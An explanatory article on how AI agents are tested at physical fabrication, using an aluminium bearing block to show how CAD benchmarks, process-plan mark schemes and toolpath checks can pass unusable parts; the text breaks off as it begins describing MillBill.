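# Measuring AI agents on physical fabrication, from specification to verified part

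## What the agent has to do, from specification to verified part

Fabrication is the making of solid objects from raw material. Workshops do most of their precise metalwork on CNC (computer numerical control) machines, which move a cutting tool along a programmed path. People design the part, decide how to cut it, clamp the metal in the machine and measure the result. AI agents have begun to take over some of this work. An agent here is an AI model that works through many steps using tools such as code, design software or a machine interface.

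Testing an agent at fabrication means giving it a written requirement and checking whether this produces a real part that meets it. The answer matters to both manufacturers and people who study the risks of AI. Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of Amodo, explains one reason why in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Andy writes that explosive growth in machine intelligence would lead to explosive growth in industry only if the physical world changed too, and that almost every precision part in production starts from an engineering drawing that somebody has to understand.

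### The example part

An aluminium bearing block is a fair example because it is simple but has one difficult feature. The block measures 60 by 40 by 20 mm. A 22 mm bore runs through its thickness, with a 5 mm bolt hole on either side. A ball bearing sits in the bore and carries a shaft, and two bolts hold the block to a frame.

The drawing allows the bore a diameter between 22.000 and 22.021 mm. This range is the bore's tolerance, and an inspector will accept the part only if the diameter lies within it. It is 0.021 mm wide, perhaps a fifth of the thickness of a sheet of office paper. The range is this narrow because the bore holds a bearing. If the bore is too large, the bearing's outer ring can creep round and wear the housing away. If it is too small, it squeezes the ring until the balls lose their running clearance, and the bearing may seize. Engineers write this range as H7, in an international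 code in which H sets the lower limit at exactly the nominal size and the number gives the width of the range. The bearing maker JTEKT lists H7 among its housing classes for an outer ring under a stationary load.

Nothing has to slide into or over the outer faces, so a designer can leave them much looser. Grade 13 in the same code would let the 60 mm length vary by 0.46 mm, about twenty times as much as the bore. Accuracy takes machine time and inspection time, so a sensible designer specifies it only where two parts meet.

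### Along the chain

The specification comes first, and most errors in it are omissions. The description of the block above gives the bore's diameter but not how square the bore must be to the base, which matters for the shaft. An experienced machinist would ask or make a reasonable assumption, and an agent has to do one or the other too.

A designer turns the specification into a CAD model, a computer description of the part's exact shape, and usually passes it on as a STEP file. The designer can get dimensions wrong or misplace holes at this step, and tolerances can also be lost, which is harder to notice. A STEP file describes the bore as a cylinder of one exact diameter, often with no tolerance attached. The agent in *MillBill* (2026), which turns CAD models into machining programs, therefore accepts drawing notes on fits, threads and surface finish as a separate, optional input. If the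 note is missing, a bore that must be accurate to 0.021 mm looks the same as a 22 mm hole for a cable.

The next step is to choose how to make the shape. Machining is subtractive, meaning it starts with stock larger than the part and cuts away the excess. In milling, a spinning cutter travels across a clamped workpiece, which suits blocks and pockets. In turning, a lathe spins the workpiece against a cutter that does not rotate, which suits shafts and other round parts. 3D printing adds material layer by layer. It can make shapes no cutter could reach, but a printed bore is rarely accurate to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, so a printed metal block would normally go to a milling machine to have its bore machined.

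So the block will be milled. The process plan is the ordered list of operations, tools, clampings and cutting settings. *MillBill* takes the standard sequence as its reference: first the faces that later measurements refer to, then rough cuts, finishing cuts, holes, and finally the removal of burrs. Drills wander and tend to cut slightly large, so a planner who has noticed the bore's tolerance on the drawing will drill the hole undersize and then ream it (with a many-edged tool of fixed diameter) or bore it (with a single cutting edge that the machinist can adjust). If the planner misses the tolerance, the plan will include only the drilling.

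Andy asked models to plan two lathe parts and found that one forgotten line in a plan could ruin everything after it. If the plan doesn't reset the position readout after the end of the bar has changed, every later length is wrong. If it leaves out the tailstock, which supports the free end of a long workpiece, the metal bends away from the tool. Some mistakes were harmless, such as choosing a chuck that takes longer to set up, but most imperfect plans that scored 95% or more still contained an error that would spoil the part.

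The plan then becomes a toolpath, the cutter's movements written as G-code for the machine. A typical line gives a position and a speed. The machine's controller follows the coordinates but has no description of the finished part, so it will drill a hole in the wrong place without detecting the error. When agents in the *MillBill* experiments wrote their own toolpath code, most of their errors were in tool offsets and in converting coordinates for the sides of the part, where the workpiece is reoriented and all its axes change. People also find this stage slow. Kahn (2025) reports in *Can AI help America make stuff again?* that programming one part takes from an hour and a half to a full day at MSP Manufacturing, an American supplier of aircraft parts. Software from CloudNC cut one of the shorter jobs to seven minutes, plus fifteen minutes of refinement by a human operator.

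The physical work at the machine is divided into setups. A setup is one clamping of the workpiece, in one orientation, in which some of the operations happen. The block needs at least two, since the machine cannot cut the face it rests on. For each setup, somebody chooses the workholding (the vice, chuck or fixture that grips the metal), loads the tools, measures their lengths and enters the workpiece's position in the controller. A metal chip 0.05 mm thick, trapped under one long edge of the block, tilts it enough for the bore to lean by 0.025 mm over its 20 mm depth. This lean is more than the whole tolerance on the diameter, and a check of the diameter alone could miss it.

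Cutting then introduces errors that are not in any file. The tool bends under load and becomes blunt. It may also start to chatter, which is a self-sustaining vibration. *Innovations in High- and Ultra-precision Machining* (2026) reports that chatter markedly worsens the surface and shortens the tool's life. A block bored while it is ten degrees above room temperature shrinks by about 0.005 mm across the bore as it cools, a quarter of the permitted range. Theo Saville, CloudNC's chief executive, told Kahn that working out how to make a part involves something like 30 subproblems, including chips, vibration, heat and the power of the machine.

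Inspection compares the finished block with the specification. Every reading has a measurement uncertainty, a range around it within which the true value probably lies, so the choice of instrument matters when the tolerance is this narrow. A part is verified once an independent inspection finds that it meets its specification.

The next step after a bad reading depends on whether the bore is too small or too large. If it measures 21.985 mm, another light pass can open it up. If it measures 22.030 mm, the block is scrap because the metal can't be put back, and the reading is useful only for the next block. Even then, someone has to work out the cause. An undersize bore may come from a worn edge, a tool that flexed, a wrong offset or a warm workpiece. If the offset was wrong, shifting it by 0.015 mm would bring the next block into range. If the cause was heat and the next block is cool when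 the machine bores it, the same shift may make that bore too large.

### Open loops and closed loops

A workshop that ran this chain once from front to back, and shipped whatever came off the machine, would be working in open loop. A closed loop uses measurements of the result to correct the next attempt. Asking a model to look over its own work does not close the loop in this sense. Andy tried it, with instructions that ranged from a bare request for a review to twenty lines of hints about common mistakes, and scores did not improve. Nothing in that review came from the part, or from a simulation of it. (The models were of the Claude Opus 4.6 generation, which newer ones have since replaced.)

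Testing software takes very little time or effort. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that a program usually comes with tests an agent can run after every edit, while a physical test takes machine time, and a simulator used in place of the machine may pass work that would fail in reality. In fabrication, an agent can check its work and use the result to correct it at four points, each requiring more resources than the one before.

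A script can check the CAD model in seconds. It measures the bore, compares it with the specification and returns the model to the designer for correction if they differ. This catches a 20 mm bore that should be 22 mm, but it doesn't test whether the part can be made.

Simulating the cut takes minutes. Software removes from a virtual block the material that the programmed cutter would sweep through, then compares the result with the design. *MillBill* does this in its harness, the software that gives a model tools, runs its actions and returns the results. The harness generates and simulates the toolpaths, repairs some defects itself and returns the others to the model, for at most three attempts. On 100 parts, the first attempt left 95.6% of the surface within 0.1 mm of the design, the second 97.2% and the third 97.4%, at an average of sixteen minutes a part. An agent running on OpenAI's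 GPT-6 Astra, which wrote its own toolpath code and got no feedback on its programs, reached 94.3%. Little of MillBill's lead over that agent comes from its model, since the same harness scored 97.0% when it followed its standard plan without a language model.

These figures are limited evidence about the bearing block, because a band of 0.1 mm is almost five times as wide as the bore's entire tolerance. The simulation also leaves out clamping and assumes a cutter that never bends, vibrates or wears, so a program that passes may still cut a bad part, as *MillBill* acknowledges.

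Correcting during the cut requires a real machine and real metal, though it may prevent damage to both. *Real-Time AI-Driven Milling Digital Twin Towards Extreme Low-Latency* (2025) describes the fast version, in which sensors measure vibration, cutting force and tool condition while a controller adjusts the milling settings. Chatter can mark a surface in well under a second, so this job probably suits a small dedicated program better than a language model that needs time to reason. The slow version is an old workshop practice in which the machinist leaves a little metal in the bore, pauses to measure the bore, and sets the last pass from the reading. An agent has plenty of time to do this if it can get the measurement.

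Remaking the part after inspection takes the most time and material of the four loops, because it requires another piece of stock, more machine time, and another round of clamping and measuring. It is also the only loop whose result reflects every source of error at once, including those that nobody thought to simulate or fit a sensor for.

### How much of the workshop the agent can reach

Two agents with the same knowledge can have very different roles, depending on their physical access. At the lowest level of access, an agent only gives advice. It writes a plan, as the models did in Andy's test, and a person decides what to do with it. The machinist who follows the plan will also correct whatever looks odd, perhaps without mentioning it.

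One level up, the agent produces the files and a workshop makes the part. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* (November 2026) presents a small device made this way, for talking to its coding agent Codex. GPT-6 Astra designed the casing, circuit board and software. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), two employees ran the project alongside their other work and had a design in under a week, and a contract manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. A production version would still need several rounds of review and changes, because the model had not always allowed for tolerances, assembly details or the manufacturer's capabilities. A good workshop sorts out such problems for its customers, so it is hard to judge the quality of the files from a finished prototype.

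Direct control of a machine removes some of that cushion. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent wrote recipes in the native language of a sputtering system, a machine that coats surfaces with very thin layers, and submitted them through a software bridge whose limits it could not change. People entered every measurement that counted towards its score, and they had set the acceptance threshold before the machine deposited anything. The equivalent for the bearing block would be an agent that loads and starts its own G-code while a person clamps the aluminium and measures the bore.

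At the highest level, the agent controls both machines and robots, so it can also move the workpiece. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a modest example, in which a language model breaks a transport task into docking, loading and unloading commands for a robot that carries workpieces between a CNC machine, a laser, a painting station and an inspection station. The agent in *JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does much more. It controls a robot arm, a circuit-board printer, a machine that places components, and the instruments that test the result. It designed a filter circuit and rehearsed the whole job in a simulation of its own bench, which exposed five defects before it had used any material. A person then read the plan and approved it in one sentence, and the agent built and tested the board in 2 hours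 39 minutes with no further human action. Printing silver ink onto a board takes less force than cutting aluminium, and nothing on that bench had to hold a block in place against a cutter.

Giving an agent more access to machines does not give it more judgement. A robot cell can load blocks all night on a routine that an engineer wrote years ago, while an agent with no hands may pick a better way to bore the hole than the machinist it advises. Andy suspects that even a model with a perfect planning score would still leave us some way from a mostly automated machine shop, with many unforeseen integration problems to solve. A finished block by itself is weak evidence of an agent's judgement, because a person may have decided to bore the hole, seen the chip in the vice, and known what to change when the gauge read 21.985. Which of these steps can an agent do without human judgement?

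## Grading the design

Design is the easiest step to test because a script can grade the agent's file without a machine, metal or an inspector. Several groups published tests of this kind in 2026, including CAD-bench, CADBench and BenchCAD, which are separate projects despite their similar names. The tests grade different properties of the file, and some of their scoring rules would give 99% to a bearing block that can't hold a bearing.

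### How an agent makes a CAD model

Most agents write a program that describes the part. With libraries such as CadQuery and build123d, a few lines of Python can describe a solid. For the bearing block, one command makes a 60 by 40 by 20 mm box, another cuts a 22 mm hole through it, and two more add the bolt holes. A geometry kernel, the software that calculates exact surfaces, turns these commands into a solid, and the script saves it as a STEP file.

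An agent can also work in a CAD application such as FreeCAD, which is free. FreeCAD stores a part as a feature tree, the ordered list of sketches, cuts and other operations that made it. If a designer changes an early sketch, FreeCAD rebuilds everything that depends on it. The agent can control FreeCAD with a script or use the screen and mouse as a person would. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can lay out a circuit board in the design program KiCad and build an animated car transmission in FreeCAD and Blender (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

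The first version is often wrong, so agents usually revise it. They run the program, read the error messages, render pictures of the part and measure it. A hole on the wrong face is easy to see in a picture, but a wrong size is hard to see. If the block spans an image 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 0.06 mm, and a 21.9 mm bore differs from a 22 mm one by less than two pixels. A single line of code can measure the bore and detect the difference.

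### From a valid file to a working part

There are four kinds of checks on the file. The weakest is a validity check, which confirms only that the program ran and produced a closed solid. A shape check compares that solid with a reference model. An interface check measures the places where the part meets other parts, such as the bore and the bolt holes. A load check simulates the forces on the part and calculates whether it would bend too far or break.

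A valid file is very weak evidence that a design meets the other criteria. The tasks in *CAD-bench* (2026) range from a plain cube to working gearboxes. For a right-angle gearbox, agents produced a valid file in 96.9% of attempts, but their average score on whether the gearbox worked was 4.0%.

Shape checks are the most common kind, and most of them use one of two measures. Volume overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is the volume that the two solids share divided by the volume that at least one of them fills:

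IoU(A, B) = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B)

Identical solids have an overlap of 1, and solids that don't touch have an overlap of 0. The correct bearing block has a volume of 39,612 cubic millimetres. If the agent forgets one bolt hole, its model has an extra 393 cubic millimetres of metal, and the overlap is 39,612 / 40,005, or 0.990. If the agent draws the bore 0.1 mm too small, the extra metal is a thin ring of 69 cubic millimetres, and the overlap is 0.998.

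Chamfer distance compares surfaces. A script scatters points over both models. For each point on the first model it finds the distance to the nearest point on the second, and averages these distances. It then does the same in the other direction and adds the two averages:

CD(P, Q) = mean over p in P of min |p − q| + mean over q in Q of min |q − p|

Some benchmarks halve the sum in the Chamfer distance or square the nearest-point distances, so Chamfer distances from different benchmarks often can't be compared. The Hausdorff distance keeps only the largest nearest-point distance. Epoch AI describes CadEval, a benchmark whose tasks start from a written prompt. It uses both measures and also checks volume and whether the program renders.

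The table shows all three measures for faulty versions of the block, with each bolt hole halfway between the bore and the end of the block.

| Fault in the CAD model | Overlap (IoU) | Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bore 0.1 mm too small | 0.998 | 0.01 mm | 0.05 mm |
| One bolt hole 1 mm out of place | 0.995 | 0.04 mm | 1 mm |
| One bolt hole missing | 0.990 | 0.15 mm | 9.5 mm |
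| All three holes missing | 0.825 | 1.3 mm | 10 mm |

None of these blocks is usable. Overlap and Chamfer distance average over the whole part, and most of this part is plain metal that is easy to get right. Going from the smallest permitted bore to the largest changes the block's volume by only about 0.04%. Hausdorff distance is much better at revealing the missing hole, but for the undersize bore it is 0.05 mm, which looks negligible unless you know that this surface holds a bearing.

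The way a script represents the solids can hide even more. Many scripts divide space into small cubes, or voxels, and count the ones that each solid fills. With 64 voxels along the block's 60 mm side, each is almost a millimetre wide, but the undersize bore moves the wall by only a twentieth of a millimetre. Other scripts convert the model to an STL file, which replaces curved surfaces with flat triangles. If 64 flat strips make up the wall of a perfect 22 mm bore, the narrowest width across it is 21.974 mm, an error larger than the bore's whole tolerance.

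### Scores for reproducing a shape

The largest well-known tests grade mainly on shape. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) contains 17,900 CadQuery programs for parts in 106 industrial families, about half of which follow dimension tables in published standards. In the main task, a model receives four views of a part and writes a program that makes it. Smaller sets of tasks cover questions about parts and programs, and 748 edits to existing programs. According to its project page, BenchCAD scores answers by voxel overlap, with no language model as judge.

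*BenchCAD*, a blog post by one of the makers of the benchmark of the same name, reports that models of that time almost always got the outline roughly right but left out threads and rounded edges. We would expect this pattern when small features have little effect on the score, though those features may simply have been harder for the models to produce.

Newer models have nearly saturated this version of the test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 95.9% for that model, compared with 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 82.1% for Claude Opus 5. The Claude figures come from runs with three modifications to the test, so small gaps between the companies mean little. The remaining error is also hard to interpret. If 95.9% is an average overlap, a model could reach it while leaving a bolt hole out of every part, since our block scores 99.0% with a bolt hole missing.

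BenchCAD 2.0 replaced it on 12 October 2026. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) describes the new version, in which agents use tools in an offline sandbox to build parts and assemblies from dimensioned engineering drawings and to reconstruct parts from rendered views. The scorer compares the results with reference geometry. On 3 November, OpenAI published average scores of 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting and 0.875 for a newer internal model, according to 凤凰网.

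That is a large rise, but OpenAI gave no details of the internal model that achieved it, so the score may not belong to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two weeks later. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 has a widely reported score on the test. The test's content is also somewhat unclear. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra首批测试结果* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, mentions recognising connections on circuit boards as well as rebuilding parts and assemblies. Chen and colleagues list no circuit-board task, so that may have been a separate test in OpenAI's post.

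凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether 0.875 reflects any real ability to manufacture things. The tolerance and assembly problems in OpenAI's prototype device are some reason to doubt that it does.

Catalogue parts and photographs are harder for AI models than tidy reference shapes. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,632 tasks from 19 categories of factory equipment. Most start from a product photograph, and the others from text, engineering drawings or rendered images. In September 2026 the team, from the supplier JD Industrial, published results for nine AI models on 1,745 single-part tasks. GPT-5.5 produced a valid CAD model most often, in 93% of tasks, but their average overlap with the reference was only 0.38. Kimi K3 had the best average overlap, 0.45, but produced a valid CAD model in only 34% of tasks. The overlap averages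 leave out failed attempts, so comparing the AI models requires both figures.

Li and colleagues rotate two solids into alignment and scale them to the same size before comparing them. This is reasonable for photographs, which rarely show how big a part is, but it means a bearing block twice the correct size would get full marks for shape.

### Scores for dimensions and interfaces

Chen and colleagues also grade the dimensions. In their 100 tasks, the agent builds 30 parts from text, builds another 30 from text and then alters them, and builds 40 from engineering drawings. It has to save a FreeCAD document with a working feature tree.

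Each part gets a geometry score, *g*, based on its volume, surface area, distribution of mass and the positions of its faces, and a specification score, *s*. If the specification lists ten or more dimensions, each one that is wrong, or that the script can't find, lowers *s* by a tenth. The task score is the harmonic mean, 2*gs*/(*g* + *s*), so it is zero if either score is zero.

Two of the tasks show why both halves are necessary. On a flat plate with a pattern of triangular openings and 86 specified dimensions, Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness got 12 dimensions wrong and scored zero, although its geometry score of 0.445 was among the highest. On a forked connector with 44 dimensions, Claude Fable 5.1 got every dimension right but scored only 0.265 for geometry. Misplaced faces can at most halve the geometry score, so the connector's volume, area or mass distribution must also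 have been wrong despite its correct dimensions.

On 24 September 2026, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code had the best overall average of 13 systems, at 61.0%. GPT-6 Astra in Codex had 56.9% and took about 14 minutes per task, less than half as long. Opus 5.5 averaged 84.7% on the drawings, up from 62.6% for Opus 5, but only 39.7% on the tasks that required an alteration. Five of those tasks defeated all 13 systems. (An earlier version of the benchmark gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.832, according to *Benchmarks for AI Models and Agents on CAD Tasks*, but it had different tasks and a different scorer.)

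Even this scorer would pass a bad bearing block. By default it accepts a dimension within 1% of the specified value. For a 22 mm bore that is 0.22 mm either way, so a bore of 21.9 mm counts as correct. The missing bolt hole would lower both scores.

Editing an existing part deserves its own test because designers do it constantly. McCarthy and Perrett (2026), at the software company Autodesk, tested models on editing requests from professional designers and found in July that even frontier models were far below the human level. Overlap with the correct part can be a misleading grade for an edit. If the task is to add a second bolt hole to a block that has one, an agent that returns the file unchanged already has an overlap of 0.990.

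CADGenBench, a public leaderboard for parts with bolt patterns, slots and other interfaces, corrects for this. HuggingAI4Engineering's *CADGenBench (Inputs)* provides either a drawing or a starting solid with an edit instruction, and the organisers keep the answers private. *CAD Generation · Agent Research Primer* gives the formula for edits:

score = 0.6 × shape gain + 0.3 × interface match + 0.1 × topology match

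Shape gain is the share of the gap between the starting part and the target that the agent closes, so an unchanged file scores zero on it. If plain overlap were the measure of shape, an agent that added the hole 1 mm out of place would raise the overlap from 0.990 to 0.995 and earn about half of the shape gain. Interface match tests whether the edited part fits the same fixture as the reference, so the misplaced hole should lose marks there. Topology match compares the numbers of separate solids, through holes and closed cavities.

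The same primer describes an agent that tried to edit a STEP file directly, ran out of time, and rewrote the whole part as a new program. Rewriting the part can work, but it risks introducing errors into any dimension that was already correct.

CAD-bench goes furthest in testing whether parts work together. It has only 17 tasks, in four tiers:

- three easy solids, such as a cube and a ring spacer
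- four medium parts, such as an L-bracket and a slotted plate
- six hard parts, including a flange, a spur gear and an M3 screw
- four functional assemblies, three of them gearboxes and one a matching bolt and nut

Scripts measure dimensions, position and threads, and a physics simulation turns the gears. The total score weights the tiers 1:2:3:4. In runs from April 2026, the best agent, GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, scored 67.7%, and the best model without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.9%. No system reached 50% on the functional tier. The agents averaged 91% on the flange, 51% on the screw and 7% on the bolt and nut. All these models are now old, and most systems ran the full set only once, so the results are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what agents can do today.

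*CAD-bench* also tests its own scorer on parts with deliberate faults, a check more benchmarks should copy. A cube in the wrong position and a solid bar in place of a gearbox both scored zero. A flange missing all four bolt holes scored 0.176. But a flange whose circle of bolt holes was 1 mm too small scored 0.800, even though it might not fit the part it bolts to.

### Strength and printability

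A load check usually relies on finite element analysis, in which software divides the part into thousands of small pieces, applies a force and calculates the stress in each. Engineering Bench's *Who grades the CAD models?* describes a test that uses this method. The part has to be within a Chamfer distance of 0.5% of its diagonal from the reference, and its calculated safety factor has to be at least 1.5. The assumed steel yields, or bends permanently, at 250 megapascals (MPa), so the highest permitted stress is about 167 MPa. The tasks get harder over six levels, from building a part and placing holes to repairing a weak design, optimising one and reasoning about assemblies. No model on the public leaderboard has passed either of the last two levels. The company behind the test sells evaluations to developers of CAD models, so it has some interest in a test that models fail.

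Simulation doesn't rely on the opinion of a human or AI judge, but it tests only the conditions that the tester sets up. The bearing block's diagonal is 74.8 mm, which makes the permitted Chamfer distance 0.37 mm. By the definition given earlier, a block missing one bolt hole has a distance of 0.15 mm, well within that limit. It is also slightly stronger than the correct block because it has more metal, so it would pass both checks unless the simulation held the part by the missing hole.

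The undersize bore would pass a strength test too. A force of 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100 kg person, produces an average pressure of only 2.3 MPa over the 22 by 20 mm area behind the bearing, and common aluminium alloys can take far more than that. Strength is the wrong thing to test on such a thick block, although it would matter a great deal for a thin bracket.

Singh and Dubey's *CADEngBench* combines a physics check with a test that changes a model's parameters, rebuilds the model and checks that its constraints still hold. For example, if somebody changed the bearing block's bore to 24 mm, the bolt holes should stay clear of it.

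Printability is separate from strength. Each printed layer rests on the one below, so a surface that leans out more than about 45 degrees from vertical tends to sag without support. *AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds these overhangs with fixed geometric rules. A language model then proposes changes, such as turning the part or adding a sloped edge, and a second model inspects pictures of the result. The demonstration used a single birdhouse, so it shows that the method can work but gives no success rate.

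The bearing block has no overhangs if its bore points upwards. If the bore lies flat, its roof overhangs, and one fix AgentsCAD can make is to turn the round hole into a teardrop. The teardrop would print well but leave a gap above the bearing. A printability check therefore has to run together with a check on the bore, or an agent can pass one with a change that should fail the other.

### Matching the check to the claim

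If the claim is only that an agent can write working CAD code, a validity check is enough. Overlap and Chamfer distance are useful for comparing models on a large set of parts. Anyone who reports them should also give the Hausdorff distance, because averages hide missing holes, and state whether the scorer rescaled the parts, since that would conceal wrong sizes.

To show that the part will fit, the tester needs to measure every dimension in the specification. The margins can be very small, because a CAD file has no wear, heat or measurement uncertainty. The tester has no good reason to accept a 21.9 mm bore when the script can measure the diameter to a thousandth of a millimetre. The tester can also place virtual copies of the bearing and bolts where they belong and check for collisions. With the 21.9 mm bore, the bearing and the block would overlap in a ring of 69 cubic millimetres. This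 check should give the whole part a single pass or fail, because a workshop can't use a flange that is only partly correct.

Tolerances need a separate check. Li and colleagues grade only the exported shape, so tolerances don't affect their scores, and the other shape scores also leave them out. For the bearing block, a tester would have to ask for a drawing or note and confirm that it gives the bore's permitted range. The tester should also check that the outer faces have looser tolerances.

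The strongest claim is that an agent can design, but most of these benchmarks barely test it. They supply the dimensions or a picture of the finished part, so the agent's job is closer to transcription. A real design task might specify the bearing, the load, the shaft height and the holes in the frame, and leave everything else open. Only interface and load checks can grade such a task fairly, because comparison with one reference model penalizes working designs that differ from it. A block 24 mm thick would probably work just as well with longer bolts, but its overlap with our 20 mm block is 0.833, almost the same as that of a block with no holes.

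A design that passes checks for valid geometry and correct dimensions may still be impossible to machine as drawn. For example, it may include a pocket with perfectly sharp inside corners, but a spinning cutter always leaves those corners round.

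## Grading the machining plan and the toolpath

People often notice a sharp-cornered pocket only when they plan the machining and find that no cutter fits. A tester can grade the process plan by comparing it with what a machinist would do, and grade the toolpath by using software to work out which metal it would remove. Most published tests grade only one, although a sensible plan can still lead to a toolpath that ruins the part.

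### Marking the plan

Adam Karvonen's *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, from April 2025, describes an early, informal test. Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype parts for rocket engines, asked models for a detailed plan to make a brass part on a lathe and a milling machine. The part, which most machinists would call routine, was about 5 mm in diameter and more than ten times as long, with two flats and a few holes.

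Almost every model failed to identify the part's features correctly, before it got to the machining. Claude 3.7, GPT-4.5, o1-pro and others missed the flats or the holes, or described nonexistent holes running along the part's length. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one in four attempts, so only its machining plans were worth assessing.

Those plans would have failed too. A rod this thin bends away from the tool or vibrates against it, and Gemini's plans usually didn't account for this. When Karvonen raised the problem, Gemini suggested supporting the free end with a tailstock, whose pressure would probably bow the soft brass. Karvonen would start with a bar about 19 mm thick and cut it down to size in a single deep pass, so that thick metal supports the cut. Gemini also proposed gripping one end of the part in a block, cutting the exposed features, then turning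 the block 90 degrees to drill a cross-hole, but the cross-hole was at the end inside the block, where no drill could reach it.

The test used one part, one judge and no score sheet, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models made than of how often they made them. Karvonen also used it to argue that automation would reach offices well before workshops. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

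Andy's 2026 test uses a mark scheme instead of a judge. The model gets an engineering drawing of a lathe part and returns a list of operations in a fixed format, giving the tool, start position and end position for each cut. A script then runs 30 to 50 pass/fail checks, such as whether rough cuts come before finishing cuts or whether the final diameter is within tolerance. The score is the percentage of checks passed.

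On the harder of the two parts, no run produced a plan that would have worked from start to finish. Models often reasoned at length and returned nothing the script could score.

The mistakes were different from the ones Karvonen saw, though the parts differ too much for a strict comparison. Every model avoided a trap that Andy had included in the list of available stock, a bar long enough for the part but with only 5 mm left over for gripping the bar and cutting the part off. The models also usually aimed their finishing cuts at the middle of the tolerance, as a careful machinist does. They had more trouble accounting for how one operation affects the next. For example, the cutter has to turn the bar at least 2 mm beyond the end of the part to leave room for the tool that cuts the part off, and most models omitted this more than half the time. The models also sometimes mistook one diameter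 on the drawing for another, or left out an operation that they had used correctly in other plans.

Since a plan that scored 95% would usually still have spoiled the part, it matters how often a model gets everything right. Suppose a model passes each of 40 checks 95% of the time, and its failures are independent. It will pass all 40 in only 13% of its plans:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

To get nine plans in ten completely right, a model would have to pass each check about 99.7% of the time if failures were independent. Real failures tend to come in groups, because one forgotten tailstock spoils several later dimensions, so the chance of a perfect plan is higher than 13% at the same average score. Grouped failures also mean that scores could jump once a model reliably remembers a few operations, as Andy expects.

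It would help if graders decided in advance which errors are fatal and reported the share of plans with none. For the bearing block, a plan that drills the bore straight to 22 mm would fail, while a plan that drills the bolt holes in an unusual order would not. The mark scheme would also have to allow for different good plans. One machinist might ream the bore and another might use a boring tool, and if the scheme assumed a boring tool, the reaming plan would lose marks for no good reason.

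Workshops plan from a drawing and a CAD model together, and Design-to-Plan, which Khan, Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, gives its agents both. *MillBill* points out that it stops before the toolpath, so its plans are never executed or checked against the part's geometry. With two documents, an agent can also match a note on the drawing, such as "22 H7", to the wrong hole in the model. *Context-Aware Mapping of 2D Drawing Annotations to 3D CAD Features* (2026) uses a language model to help with this matching.

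Asking a model questions about machining takes less work than having it write a plan and grading that. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) used 155 questions on matters such as tool sizes, cutting speeds and tolerances. The paper illustrates the risk of a wrong answer with a model that recommends an 8 mm drill for a quarter-inch screw thread. The usual drill is about 5.1 mm, and the screw is 6.35 mm across, so it would drop through an 8 mm hole. A small model with 3 billion parameters matched GPT-4o on the questions once it could draw on a database of facts from handbooks and data sheets.

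Looking things up seems to be a good remedy for wrong drill sizes. It's less clear that this would help with the plans in Andy's test, where models left out operations, evidently not for lack of knowledge.

### From the plan to the cutter's movements

The most direct way to get a toolpath is to ask a language model for the G-code. *GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) tried this with four models, all now old, on six simple jobs such as milling a square, milling a circle and drilling a grid of holes. Its software checks for unknown commands, code after the end of the program, fast moves while the tool is cutting, and sideways moves while a drill is in its hole. It then calculates the Hausdorff distance between the programmed path and the one the user asked for. If any check fails, the software sends the error back to the model for another attempt.

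Two of the models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, passed every job when they received a structured list of dimensions, speeds and positions. They succeeded about 80% of the time when they received a free-form description.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the structured list included the path itself, so the model mostly had to rewrite coordinates as G-code. The path comparison also uses only the horizontal coordinates, so it wouldn't detect a pocket cut to the wrong depth. The Hausdorff distance doesn't depend on the order of the points. If the script compares only the corners of a square, a program that visits them in the wrong order has a distance of zero, even though it cuts a diagonal groove across the middle.

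A better check works out which metal the movements would remove. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CNCGEN*, trained a specialised model on about 50,000 synthetic machining jobs. It predicts the operations and their toolpaths one step at a time and keeps a running record of the metal that is left. To grade the result, they use a removal score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*P* is the share of the removed metal that should have been removed, and *R* is the share of the unwanted metal that the program removed. The score is close to 1 only if both *P* and *R* are.

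In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues stopped the toolpath stage from using the record of remaining metal. The model still got the whole sequence of operations exactly right in 82.6% of jobs, compared with 82.9% before. But the removal score fell from 0.90 to 0.31, and the share of the finished part that the cutter removed by mistake rose from 0.8% to 1.7%. A tester who graded only the plans would have rated the two versions as equal. One who used volume overlap with the finished part would have rated them as nearly equal, because the overlap fell only from 0.953 to 0.933.

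The full version also did fairly well on 800 real machining jobs that it had not trained on, with a removal score of 0.81, though it left 18% of the unwanted metal in place. The evaluation divides space into 4 mm cells, which is much too coarse for measuring fits, since the bearing block's bolt holes are only 5 mm across.

### How MillBill works

MillBill, from November 2026, measures its toolpaths much more finely. A language model makes the machining decisions, and the harness does all the geometry.

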